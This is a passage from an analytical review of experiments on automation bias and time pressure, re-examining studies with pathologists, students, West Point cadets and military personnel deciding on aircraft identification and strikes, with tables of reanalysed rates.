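In the smaller experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute sessions with and without timers. Among those who saw the advice first, agreement with faulty advice was 51% without timers and 56% with them, not a significant difference. Participants who had worked against timers tended to stay fast after the timers disappeared, which made the two kinds of session more alike. If operators behave the same way, those who practise only in extreme haste could keep rushing even when they have time to check.

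The effect of a time limit may also depend on which part of the trial it shortens. Swaroop and colleagues describe experiments by Cao and others that separately varied the time people had to answer on their own and the time they had to reconsider after seeing the AI's advice. Less time for the first answer did not consistently increase reliance on the AI, and less time to reconsider usually reduced it. A possible explanation is that people in a hurry favour whichever answer is already available, which is their own if they answered first and the aid's if they saw the advice first.

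### A ten-second limit for pathologists

Rosbach and colleagues are often cited for the claim that time pressure makes automation bias more severe but not more common. In their study, 28 specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold used in genetic testing. The specialists made 560 estimates with computer advice, half of them under a ten-second countdown. They abandoned a correct first answer after wrong advice in 19 of the 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 of the 280 without it.

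Time pressure may have made a difference even though the counts were identical. If the estimates were independent, counts this small would be compatible with a true difference of about four percentage points in either direction, which is large compared with a rate of 7%.

Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made the bias more severe, but this claim rests on the same 38 cases, which were too few for a formal analysis. In those cases, the specialists' aided estimates missed the true percentage by an average of 19.4 points without the countdown and 27.8 points with it. The errors varied so widely that, by a simple test, a gap this large between two groups of 19 would arise by chance almost one time in five. The result justifies a larger experiment, but it is weak evidence that time pressure makes each mistake worse.

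Rosbach and colleagues also found that the specialists moved further towards the aid's figure under time pressure. The measure of this, a variant of the weight of advice, rose from 0.49 to 0.55 over all the aided estimates, a statistically significant increase. But the variant also counts movement away from the advice, so more erratic estimates under time pressure could raise it somewhat even if the aid had no more influence.

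Without the aid, the countdown increased the average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points. With the aid, it rose from 11.7 to 12.2, which was not a significant increase. A direct test found no significant difference between the two increases, so these results do not establish that the aid protected the specialists from haste, and they do not exclude the rival hypothesis. The 2026 paper *Stuck on Suggestions* appears to analyse the same experiment, so the two papers should count as one piece of evidence.

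Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that pathologists seldom face a countdown for each slide. Pathologists usually have to finish a number of slides by a deadline. An officer who must clear hundreds of possible targets in an hour is under similar pressure, but can still spend a minute on one doubtful case and two seconds on an obvious one. A time limit on each case prevents that, so experiments with countdowns may misjudge how well people cope with a heavy workload.

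### Asking the computer for a plan

Time pressure can also affect whether people ask for a recommendation. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support System*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had 16 people, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, match missiles on ships to missions. Participants could do this by hand or ask the software for a plan. The software's plans always met the fixed requirements, such as the right type of warhead, but were usually not the best available.

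Each participant worked through two five-minute scenarios. In one, new orders reversed the priorities after three and a half minutes, leaving 90 seconds to plan again. The odds of making more requests to the software were about twice as high in this scenario (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42), and plan quality did not differ significantly between the two.

But the new orders added work as well as time pressure. Someone who has to make a second plan has a reason to ask the software again, even with plenty of time. Boussemart and colleagues found no significant difference in requests during the first three and a half minutes, which suggests the two scenarios were equally hard up to that point, but doesn't separate the effect of the short deadline from that of having to replan. A better comparison would give everyone the new orders and vary only the time left.

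Interviews afterwards suggest that time pressure can also stop people from using a helpful aid. Several participants said they later realised they should have asked the software for help when the orders changed, but had been under too much pressure to think clearly. Others avoided it because they disliked relying on an unfamiliar algorithm they knew was imperfect. The best result in the hurried scenario came from a participant who thought the software's plans were good enough, asked for one and then improved it by reassigning a pair of missiles.

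The experiment is evidence about demand for help under time pressure. It is only indirect evidence about automation bias, because asking for a plan is different from following a wrong one. The software's plans never broke a fixed requirement, so nobody had to notice and reject an unusable one.

### Did a 30-second limit triple the odds?

Gupta (2026), in a Stanford Daily opinion article titled *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, writes that a 30-second limit "roughly tripled the odds" that people would surrender to a faulty AI rather than override it. The claim comes from a University of Pennsylvania preprint, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026). Participants attempted short puzzles in which a tempting wrong answer comes to mind before the right one. They could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had instructed to give the right answer on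 some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, at random.

In the experiment on time pressure, 228 people had 30 seconds for each puzzle and 257 had no limit. Everyone also solved one puzzle with no chatbot available.

| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Consulted the chatbot when it was available | 53.9% | 49.9% |
| Followed it after consulting it, when it was wrong | 74.6% | 72.3% |
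| Followed it after consulting it, when it was right | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Accuracy on the puzzle without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Accuracy on puzzles with the chatbot available | 51.9% | 38.9% |

The time limit did not make people follow wrong advice more often. It lowered accuracy by about 14 points without the chatbot and 13 points with it, almost exactly as the rival hypothesis predicts. The rate at which people followed right advice seems to have fallen more than the rate for wrong advice, though the difference between the two changes was not statistically significant. Typing a question and reading the reply used part of the 30 seconds, which may have left some people too little time to use what they read.

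The tripled odds come from another analysis, in which Shaw and Nave pooled all three of their experiments. Of the trials on which people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they compared those where people followed it with those where people rejected its answer and solved the puzzle. Under the time limit, successful rejections fell from about 18% of these trials to 6%. Failed rejections, where people resisted the chatbot but still gave a wrong answer, rose from about 6% to 14%. That leaves about 76% of trials on which people followed the wrong advice without the limit and 80% with it. (These shares are somewhat higher than those in the table, apparently because the two analyses count trials differently.)

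The odds of following the chatbot rather than rejecting it and answering correctly therefore rose from about 4 to 1 to about 13 to 1. Shaw and Nave's statistical model puts the ratio between these odds at 3.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.03 to 9.88, so the true increase could be almost zero or nearly tenfold. Gupta's wording is close to the statistic, but readers could easily take it to mean that three times as many people followed the faulty AI. The ratio tripled mainly because fewer of the people who rejected the AI's answer found the right one. Shaw and Nave also counted running out of time as a wrong answer.

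Rejecting a wrong recommendation is enough to reach the right answer in some targeting decisions but not in others. If an aid can only say "friendly" or "enemy", an operator who rejects the wrong label is left with the right one. An operator who rejects the wrong choice of weapon still has to find a better one among many, and a short deadline may not leave enough time, even if the operator noticed the error. Measuring only how often people accept wrong advice would miss the cases where they reject it but run out of time to find a better option.

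### How often and how much

The results look less contradictory once the frequency of following wrong advice is separated from the damage that haste does.

| Experiment | Did haste make people follow wrong advice more often? | What did haste do to accuracy? | Hypothesis favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rieger and Manzey, advice before inspection | Unclear | Lowered it with and without an aid | Rival |
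| Rieger and Manzey, advice after inspection | Unclear | Lowered it only without an aid | Neither clearly |
| Rieger and colleagues | Unclear | Lowered it about equally with and without an aid | Rival |
| Hua and colleagues | Possibly, but not significantly | Lowered first answers more than final ones | Neither clearly |
| Swaroop and colleagues, larger experiment | Yes, with advice first | Lowered it a lot without an aid and a little with one | Usual |
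| Rosbach and colleagues | No sign of it | Possibly made the mistakes larger | Neither clearly |
| Boussemart and colleagues | Not tested | No significant change | Neither |
| Shaw and Nave, time-limit experiment | No | Lowered it about equally with and without the chatbot | Rival |

Only Swaroop and colleagues found that time pressure significantly increased how often people agreed with faulty advice, and some of that agreement may have been coincidence. Time pressure impaired people's unaided performance much more consistently. A commander who shortens the time for a decision should therefore expect more mistakes, but has less reason to assume that most of the additional mistakes will come from deferring to the computer.

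A time limit prevents a full check when it is shorter than the time a person needs to read the recommendation and test it against other evidence. The length of the limit therefore explains little by itself. Thirty seconds was severe for a reasoning puzzle, while most people can search a suitcase image in less than ten. In the earlier model, where a full check takes 12 seconds, cutting the limit from 60 seconds to 20 would not affect checking, but cutting it from 15 to 5 would rule out a full check.

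Operators can check a recommendation faster if the aid shows its reasons in a form that is easy to verify. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that people managing unmanned vehicles have used automated advice more accurately, without deciding more slowly, when given more information about the automation's reasoning. Ten seconds might therefore be enough to properly check a recommendation on one display but too short to check the same recommendation on another.

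## Identifying aircraft in seconds: the public and West Point cadets

Two linked survey experiments closely resemble the example of the operator who has ten seconds to call an aircraft friendly or enemy. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) describes the first, a 2022 survey of about 9,000 adults in nine countries. In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 similar people from the earlier survey. The cadets followed wrong advice from an AI less than half as often, but it is much less certain that their education was the reason.

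### One round of the task

Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. A guide showed them how to tell by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They practised on five aircraft, with clear pictures, no time limit and immediate feedback. They then completed ten test rounds, five easier followed by five harder.

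In an easier round, the picture is partly obscured and the participant has ten seconds to answer. A participant who answers "friendly" might then get a message from a team member, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, identifying the aircraft as an enemy. The message also says that the adviser either "has undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions or is "still undergoing testing". It reminds the participant of the first answer and asks for a final one. In a harder round, the participant has seven seconds and one of the three features is completely hidden.

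The sample message in Kahn and colleagues' appendix appears without the picture of the aircraft, so participants probably had to check the advice against their memory. Neither study reports decision times, so the experiments test how advice changes people's answers but not whether it helps them answer faster.

For each round, the researchers chose one of nine conditions at random. Eight were combinations of adviser (AI or human), description (well tested or still in testing) and advice (right or wrong). In the ninth, participants learned that their team could not reach them, and their first answer stood. The advice was wrong in half of the advice conditions and the question had only two possible answers, so, unknown to participants, even a supposedly well-tested adviser was no more accurate than a coin toss.

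### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most, because they may overestimate how well they understand it. The researchers compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill in a subject overrate their own ability. People who know nothing about AI may distrust it, and people who know a lot have learned its limits. The researchers combined each participant's familiarity with AI, experience of using it and factual knowledge of it into an index of AI background from 0 to 1.

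The results followed the expected curve. According to Horowitz and Kahn's statistical model, people with the lowest AI background changed their answer after 20% of AI recommendations. The rate peaked at 25%, then fell to 16% for people with the highest background. For familiarity alone, the rate rose more steeply, from 19% to 29%, then fell to 22%.

The evidence is stronger for the rise than for the fall, because few participants knew much about AI. The average index was 0.23, and only 25 of 9,016 people answered both knowledge questions perfectly. The published equation gives a rate of 16% only at an index of 1, which nobody reached. At 0.86, the highest score in the summary table, it gives about 19%, close to where the curve began.

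The peak also shows where people changed their answers most, for better or worse, which is not necessarily where they relied on AI too much. A figure in the appendix gives a closer measure of good judgement, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rather than introduced one. Among people who did poorly in practice, this share rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased. Better-informed people may have chosen better occasions to follow the advice, but the share would also be higher in a group that started with more wrong answers, even if it changed its answers at random.

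Participants changed their answers 3 to 4 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. The shorter time limit may have contributed, but those rounds also hid a feature and always came last. Following the advice more often was reasonable when participants couldn't check it without the hidden feature. The experiment therefore can't show whether people are more prone to automation bias with seven seconds than with ten.

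### How often wrong advice succeeded

For comparison with the cadets, Kahn and colleagues selected everyone in the 2022 survey who was 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias using only the AI advice given in the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to identify the aircraft.

The public followed wrong AI advice 143 times, and the cadets did so 20 times. The rate depends on the number of rounds used as the denominator.

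| Rounds counted | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| All easier rounds with AI advice | 143 of 1,592 (9.0%) | 20 of 516 (3.9%) |
| Only those with wrong advice (about half) | 143 of about 796 (18%) | 20 of about 258 (8%) |
| Only those with wrong advice and a right first answer (estimated) | 143 of about 414 (35%) | 20 of about 199 (10%) |

The first row shows the automation bias rates that Kahn and colleagues report. These rates roughly double when the rounds with correct advice are left out, since nobody could make this mistake in those rounds. Their statistical model also leaves out those rounds, and it adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and beliefs about AI. It predicts rates of 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets, almost the same as the rates in the second row, which come from simple division.

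The second row still includes rounds in which participants had already given the wrong answer before the AI recommended it. Kahn and colleagues do not report how often first answers were right, so the third row assumes they were right as often as in practice, which averaged 52% for the public and 77% for the cadets. On that assumption, the public gave up about 35% of their right answers when the AI contradicted them, and the cadets gave up about 10%. Because the cadets had proportionally more right answers to lose, the true gap may be wider than the published one.

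The third row is a rough estimate, because the test pictures were harder than the practice pictures and people had less time. The cadets' rates in every row depend on just 20 mistakes. In the statistical model, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were 61% lower than the public's, with a 95% confidence interval from 19% to 81% lower. The groups probably differ, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

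### The "algorithm aversion" rates

Kahn and colleagues also report that the public rejected correct advice in 45.1% of rounds and the cadets in 44.4%. They conclude that people were much more likely to reject correct advice than to accept incorrect advice. They also conclude that whatever protected the cadets from automation bias did not make them less averse to algorithms.

The published numbers suggest another explanation. The rates seem to include rounds in which the participant's first answer was right and the AI agreed with it. Kahn and colleagues define following advice as switching to the recommended answer, so the analysis apparently counts participants who had already given that answer as having rejected the advice.

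Kahn and colleagues write that they selected rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but the number of rounds suggests that they included all the easier rounds with AI advice. The 702 members of the public completed 3,510 easier rounds. Four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, which should give about 1,560 rounds, and the analysis has 1,592. The same calculation gives about 524 rounds for the cadets, and the analysis has 516. Advice that is right half the time at random will contradict half of anyone's first answers, however skilled they are, so selecting only the contradictions should have left about 800 rounds for the public and 260 for the cadets.

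The counts of rejected advice are even harder to explain otherwise. The cadets supposedly rejected correct AI advice 229 times, but they received it in only about 258 of the easier rounds. If all 229 were real rejections, their first answers were wrong in at least 89% of those rounds, although they had got 77% right in practice and guessing would be wrong only half the time. For the public's 718 rejections in about 796 rounds with correct advice, the figure would be at least 90%.

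This is an inference from the published totals, because the appendix does not separate rounds by whether the first answer was right. If it is correct, many of the supposed rejections came from people who were right the first time and kept their answer. In that case, the rates are not evidence that people rejected right advice more readily than they accepted wrong advice, or that the two groups were equally averse.

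The true rejection rates are hard to recover. Subtracting the published rejections from the estimated number of rounds with correct advice suggests that the cadets switched to correct advice about 29 times and the public about 78 times. If first answers were as accurate as in practice, correct advice contradicted the cadets about 59 times and the public about 382 times. The cadets would then have accepted about half of this advice and the public about a fifth, making the cadets much less averse to algorithms.

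But the 29 is a small difference between two larger numbers, and chance variation in how many rounds had right advice could move it by about 20 in either direction. The estimates also imply that the public gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones (35% versus 20%), which would be strange. Perhaps their first answers were more accurate in the test than in practice. Kahn and colleagues could resolve this by publishing separate counts for the rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer.

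### Does military education protect people?

The researchers compared two existing groups and did not train anyone, although Defense One reported the cadets' result as a success for training in *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026). Horowitz told the publication that the study "suggests" training to reduce automation bias "could be effective". Kahn and colleagues write that the cause of the difference is beyond the scope of their paper, although they think training is a likely explanation.

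A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at identifying aircraft. The public got 52% right in practice, hardly better than guessing, even though they had clear pictures and unlimited time. Someone who has learned from feedback that they are guessing has little to lose by accepting advice from an AI that has supposedly been tested extensively. The cadets got 77% right, so they had better reason to keep their own answers. The public's low score may also mean that many did not understand the task or paid little attention. The cadets took part through their own academy and may have tried harder.

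Some evidence suggests that skill does not explain the whole gap. In Kahn and colleagues' model, which adjusts for practice scores, the cadets still followed wrong advice less often than the public. In the nine-country survey, people who got no practice aircraft right changed their answer after just over 25% of AI recommendations, compared with 18% for those who got all five right. The cadets got an average of 1.25 more practice aircraft right than the public. If switching fell with skill at the same rate among cadets, that advantage would lower their switching rate by less than 2 percentage points. The summary tables, which cover all kinds of advice, show rates of 23% for the public and 14% for the cadets.

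But five practice aircraft are a crude measure of skill, since half of all people who guess will get at least three right. Adjusting for practice scores therefore removes only part of the effect of skill. Skilled people are also right more often at first, which gives them more chances to switch to a wrong answer, but they have better reason to keep their answers. These two effects may have cancelled out, so skill may still matter even though the model showed no significant relationship between practice scores and following wrong advice.

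Kahn and colleagues suggest that knowledge of AI partly explains the difference between the cadets and the public. The cadets averaged 0.41 on an index of AI background and the public averaged 0.25, which they say puts the cadets further along the Dunning-Kruger curve, where people rely on AI more appropriately. In the averages from the 2022 survey, reliance peaks at an index score of around 0.2. But the curve that Horowitz and Kahn fitted to the data peaks at about 0.42, which would put the average cadet near the point where people rely on AI most. Kahn and colleagues calculate the index slightly differently, so the scores are not exactly comparable. In Kahn and colleagues' own model, AI background was not significantly linked to following wrong advice, but the model tested only for a straight-line relationship and could have missed a curve.

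The three years between the surveys make the effect of AI knowledge harder to judge. OpenAI released ChatGPT after the public had taken part, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI comes from its wider use by 2025. They argue that the surveys are still comparable because recognising an aircraft's wings and tail does not depend on knowing about technology. This is a good argument about people's ability to do the task, but a weaker one about their willingness to take an AI's advice, which three years of using chatbots may have raised or lowered. Surveying the public again in 2025 would have removed the problem.

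The cadets treated both kinds of adviser much the same. If lessons about AI made the difference, one might expect them to be especially careful with advice from an AI.

| Rounds in which participants changed their answer | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| After advice from an AI | 12.1% | 6.5% |
| After advice from a human analyst | 11.1% | 6.1% |
| After advice from a well-tested adviser | 11.7% | 8.5% |
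| After advice from an adviser still in testing | 11.4% | 4.6% |

(These rates are about half of the 23% and 14% in the summary tables. Kahn and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, but the public changed their answers considerably more often on either set of figures.)

The difference between AI and human advice was not statistically significant in either group. The cadets changed their answers about half as often as the public, whether the advice came from AI or a human. This seems to reflect confidence in their own answers, or a general reluctance to change them, more than an understanding of the limits of machines. Comparing how often each group followed wrong advice from the human analyst would test this directly, but Kahn and colleagues give the 9.0% and 3.9% rates for AI advice only.

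The result also raises doubts about whether automation bias is specific to automation, since the public in this comparison may have relied too much on advice in general. In the full nine-country survey, neither human nor AI advisers were consistently more persuasive. People changed their answers most often when advised by a well-tested human analyst, but if the adviser was still in testing, they were more likely to follow an AI than a human.

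Responses to the advisers' descriptions provide better evidence that education matters. The cadets changed their answers almost twice as often for an adviser described as well-tested as for one described as still in testing, a statistically significant difference, while the young, university-educated public hardly distinguished between them. Kahn and colleagues connect this with West Point's aim of teaching "justified confidence", meaning trust that matches a system's accuracy. The descriptions were the only information the cadets had about the quality of the advice. Using them did not help in the experiment, because both kinds of adviser were equally unreliable, but in service a well-tested system should usually deserve more trust.

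Even this may have more to do with who attends West Point than with what it teaches. The academy selects its students, and 59% of the cadets had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, compared with 36% of the public. The cadets also came from a single American institution, while the public came from nine countries, and the model does not adjust for country. Researchers could separate the effect of a course on AI from the effect of selection by giving the course to a random half of the cadets and then testing them all. Comparing new cadets with those about to graduate would be easier and still useful, although the two groups might differ in other ways.

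The result may not apply to other soldiers. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". Kahn and colleagues recommend similar experiments with non-commissioned officers and with mid- and late-career officers, who may have had less instruction in AI but more experience of operations. A larger study of 2,015 Israeli military personnel also found little sign of automation bias, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). But its participants were deciding on attacks, where the possible harm to civilians gave them another reason to reject a recommendation.

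## Military personnel deciding whether to strike

An operator may accept a computer's assessment that a building holds enemy fighters and still refuse to bomb it because families live next door. Researchers in Australia, Belgium and Israel have studied how cadets, officers and other military personnel decide whether to strike. Their results seem to conflict. Computer labels made no measurable difference to Australian trainees, and Israeli personnel trusted a computer's targets less than a human analyst's, but an AI adviser swayed Belgian cadets.

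Part of the conflict comes from what the researchers measured. They can count commission errors only if the task has a correct answer and the aid is sometimes wrong. The Australian experiment meets both conditions most clearly.

### Labels on a gunner's screen

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues (2024) tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy. Each trainee played the gunner of a remotely controlled weapon, protecting colleagues on a reconnaissance mission 500 metres away. The trainees watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each, in which a stranger approached or walked past a colleague and produced an object. The object was a rifle or a camera in one set of clips and a gun or a phone in the other. Trainees moved a crosshair with a mouse and clicked to shoot, or let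 the clip run out.

The participants' orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. The researchers therefore counted shooting as correct if the stranger in a clip produced a weapon, and holding fire as correct otherwise. Some clips had no labels. Others had text labels that imitated those of object-recognition software, and these imitations were sometimes wrong.

*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes the same experiment more fully. The first 54 trainees saw clear footage, and the labels had no effect on them. The researchers suspected that these trainees could see the objects too well to need labels, so they showed another 27 trainees darker, lower-resolution footage.

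| Share of correct decisions | Correct label | No label | Wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear footage, 54 trainees | 78.6% | 78.2% | 75.9% |
| Blurred footage, 27 trainees | 69.4% | 66.7% | 72.2% |

(The longer account attributes these percentages to the rifle-and-camera clips alone, but they match its averages for all the clips.)

None of the differences between labels was statistically significant. With blurred footage, trainees did best when the labels were wrong, which is presumably chance.

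A result that is not significant can still be consistent with a sizeable effect, and the published standard errors show how large that effect could be. The next table uses the researchers' statistical model to estimate how often a trainee who decides correctly on 80% of unlabelled clips would decide correctly when the labels are wrong.

| Clips | Best estimate with wrong labels | 95% confidence interval |
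|---|---|---|
| Rifle or camera, clear | 75% | 60% to 86% |
| Rifle or camera, blurred | 91% | 78% to 97% |
| Gun or phone, clear | 78% | 52% to 92% |
| Gun or phone, blurred | 75% | 40% to 93% |
| All four combined | 80% | 71% to 87% |

(The calculation assumes that the researchers spread the labels evenly over the clips, and it treats the four estimates as independent.)

Taken together, the clips suggest that wrong labels had no effect, but the results are also compatible with a drop of up to about nine percentage points in a trainee's score. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice in about 8% of the rounds in which they received it, and an effect of that size could easily go undetected here. A drop of 20 points or more looks unlikely, at least for labels like these.

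Trainees also had little reason to use the labels. If right and wrong labels were equally common, as the design suggests, a label was no better than a coin toss, and the best policy was to ignore it. Dobos and colleagues had warned trainees that labels could be wrong, and suggest that the warning may have made some disregard the labels entirely. They also suggest that people are more comfortable relying on their own eyes.

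Experience during the task probably reinforced the warning. Many trainees said that they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake. If a trainee saw four right and four wrong labels in random order, there was a 79% chance that at least one of the first two was wrong. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend making the labels 80% reliable in future experiments. That would be a better test, because people could benefit from trusting the labels but could still be misled by trusting them too much.

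The trainees also had ample time to decide. Several complained that the clips were too slow and lacked urgency, and Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues think the slow pace may have made trainees rely less on the labels. The published results don't include the time from the start of a clip to the shot, so they cannot show whether correct labels helped anyone decide sooner.

After each clip, trainees said how they felt the labels had affected their decision. When the labels were wrong, 34.2% of answers reported a negative effect with clear footage and 45.2% with blurred footage. The researchers take this as a sign that people rely on labels more when they cannot see well, but the trainees' choices offer little support for this. Trainees might also have answered "negatively" because a label distracted them, even if they then ignored it. Their self-assessments were also a poor guide because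 they were overwhelmingly confident even in their incorrect decisions.

### Shooting the person with the camera

The trainees' most serious mistakes were shooting people who held a camera, which had an unusual shape. In the researchers' model, when a stranger wore military clothing and the labels on the screen were wrong, trainees decided correctly about 94% of the time if the stranger held a rifle and 32% if the stranger held a camera. With blurred footage, these figures were 87% and 20%.

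Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues nevertheless conclude that trainees hesitated to shoot. They report that with clear footage, trainees held fire in 96.1% of the cases where that was right and shot in 68.9% of the cases where that was right. These figures are inconsistent with the ones for the camera. They make sense if, instead, 96.1% of all decisions to hold fire were correct and 68.9% of all shots were correct.

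On that reading, with weapons in half the clips, trainees who saw clear footage shot about 98% of the armed strangers and 44% of the unarmed ones. Those who saw blurred footage shot about 93% and 55%. They were therefore too ready to shoot, which is the opposite of what the researchers concluded.

An aid could have helped most in these clips, by correcting trainees who mistook the camera for a weapon. Over all the clips, however, correct labels raised accuracy by less than three points compared with no labels. The published model averages the effect of labels over armed and unarmed strangers, so it does not show whether correct labels saved any of the people with cameras. If trainees ignored correct labels in these clips, their distrust led to serious errors, although it was reasonable because the labels were so often wrong.

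### Four seconds to launch an attack

Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) used a much tighter time limit in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*. Thirty-six cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels played drone pilots deciding whether to attack a group of enemies. They had 15 seconds per decision in half of the blocks and 4 seconds in the other half, and the next trial began if they ran out of time. They worked with and without an AI, whose recommendation appeared after they had reviewed the scenario but before they chose.

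The researchers used three types of scenario. In some, an attack was clearly justified because it put no civilians or infrastructure at risk. In others, it was clearly wrong because there were no enemies or the likely harm outweighed the military benefit. The rest were moral dilemmas with no agreed correct answer, in which attacking would endanger civilians or infrastructure and holding back might endanger allied troops.

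Participants attacked in 95.8% of the clearly justified cases, 1.8% of the clearly wrong ones and 60.3% of the dilemmas. Scenario type is the only factor that Salatino and colleagues report as affecting attack choices. The published statistics imply that this analysis included only about 28 of the 36 participants, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of the AI or the time limit.

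Even a larger sample might not have revealed over-reliance, because the researchers counted how often people attacked and not how often they agreed with the AI. Suppose a participant working alone would attack in 18 of 30 dilemmas, and an AI also recommends attacking in 18, but some of them are different ones. The participant will attack 18 times whether they ignore the AI or copy every recommendation. Salatino and colleagues also do not say whether the AI's advice was ever wrong, so there may have been no commission errors to find.

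### Feeling less responsible

Participants' sense of responsibility did change. After each decision, they saw a picture of its outcome, then rated their responsibility from −100 ("not at all responsible") to 100 ("fully responsible").

| Average rating of responsibility | |
|---|---|
| Without the AI | 75.2 |
| With the AI | 69.1 |
| 15-second limit | 73.3 |
| 4-second limit | 70.8 |

Both differences were statistically significant but small, at about 6 and 2.4 points on a 200-point scale, and participants still felt largely responsible in every condition. In the dilemmas, the shorter limit lowered the average from 73.8 to 70.3.

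Salatino and colleagues write that the drop in responsibility ratings under the 4-second limit supports the hypothesis that time pressure may lead to over-reliance on automation. But people can feel less responsible without relying too much on the AI. Someone who checks a recommendation carefully and agrees with it may reasonably feel that the AI shares some of the responsibility. Someone with only 4 seconds may feel less responsible because there was no time to think, and the ratings fell under time pressure when averaged across trials with and without the AI. The ratings may also reflect how the attack turned out, because participants had just seen the outcome.

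How responsible people feel could still matter if it affects how carefully they check. In Skitka's flight simulator, students who felt they could offload responsibility onto the monitor followed more of its wrong instructions, although they reported this feeling only afterwards. To test the link, researchers need to measure how responsible people feel and how often they follow wrong advice in the same experiment, and see whether the two change together.

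In a later Belgian preprint, *Split-Second Decisions*, cadets and officers again played drone operators under high or low time pressure, but this time some of the AI's suggestions were obviously wrong. Participants were more likely to make the wrong or morally questionable choice when the AI recommended it. This is the clearest sign of automation bias in these military experiments, because participants could see from the scenario that the suggestion was bad.

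Time pressure did not make participants follow wrong suggestions more often, but it appeared to deepen the drop in felt responsibility that came with the AI. If feeling less responsible made people defer to the AI, time pressure should also have made them defer more. Participants also seemed to adjust their sense of responsibility when the AI made a mistake, so the feeling may partly be a judgement of the AI's performance, made after the decision.

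It is less certain which choices are wrong in the dilemmas. In *Split-Second Decisions*, five officers assessed 128 situations and judged 55 of them morally demanding. Five other officers then said whether they would attack in each of those 55. The researchers kept 15 in which at least one officer would. Across these 15, the officers chose to attack 20% of the time, which means that exactly one of the five favoured attacking in each dilemma.

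A recommendation to attack in such a case goes against a clear majority, but one experienced officer agrees with it. The earlier Belgian study also had 15 dilemmas in each block. If they were the same dilemmas, its participants attacked about three times as often as the officers (60% versus 20%), apparently with or without an AI.

### When the adviser leans one way

An AI's influence is much easier to detect when the AI consistently favours attacking or consistently favours restraint. The Brussels researchers and their colleagues tested both kinds in *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Scientific Reports, 2025). Cadets played drone operators in one block without an AI, one with an "aggressive" AI and one with a "conservative" AI. The AI's inputs influenced their decisions in the dilemmas.

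This is compatible with the time-limit study, which did not report an AI effect. Changes of mind add up and alter the total number of attacks when every recommendation favors the same choice, but they can cancel out when some recommendations favor striking and others oppose it.

The experiment shows that the AI's advice influenced cadets, but that influence is not necessarily bias. When a decision is close, it can be reasonable to follow an adviser's recommendation, especially if the adviser may know something more. But if a cadet would attack on the aggressive AI's advice and hold back on the conservative AI's advice in the same situation, the choice of software determines the decision. If one of those decisions is better, one of the AIs must lead the cadet to the worse one. An armed force that sets how aggressive its software is may therefore also be setting how aggressive its operators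 are, even if a person makes every final decision.

The cadets said they felt less responsible when working with either AI, but an indirect measure of their sense of agency (the feeling of having caused the result) rose in the dilemmas. The findings on responsibility in these studies therefore depend a good deal on how researchers measure it.

People may respond this way to advice in general, whether it comes from a machine or a person. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months with an assistant in command-and-control exercises. The assistant was a robot with a humanlike face for 41 cadets and a human for the other 21. Afterwards, each cadet faced a wartime dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. They answered first alone, then after the assistant advised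 minimising total deaths, which favoured saving the soldiers, and finally after the assistant advised minimising civilian deaths instead.

After the first piece of advice, 20 of the 41 cadets with the robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with the human. The proportions were nearly identical, but with groups this small, the study could have missed a difference of about 25 percentage points. Of the 30 cadets who changed, 28 changed again after the opposite advice, and 16 ended with their original answer.

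The dilemma had no correct answer, so these changes do not show that cadets trusted the assistant too much. There was also no control group that answered three times without advice. Still, if a cadet moves towards saving soldiers and then back towards saving civilians without learning anything new about the situation, the cadet is probably responding to whichever consideration the assistant mentioned last.

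### Israeli personnel and recommended strikes

The largest experiments on the subject point towards distrust of AI. In *Black Box Warfare* (published online in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July 2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross describe two experiments, with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel, that used a detailed replica of a real targeting aid. According to the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the researchers planned to have personnel assess intelligence about targets from either an AI or human analysts and see which they deferred to more.

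In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the aid, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property). The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias.

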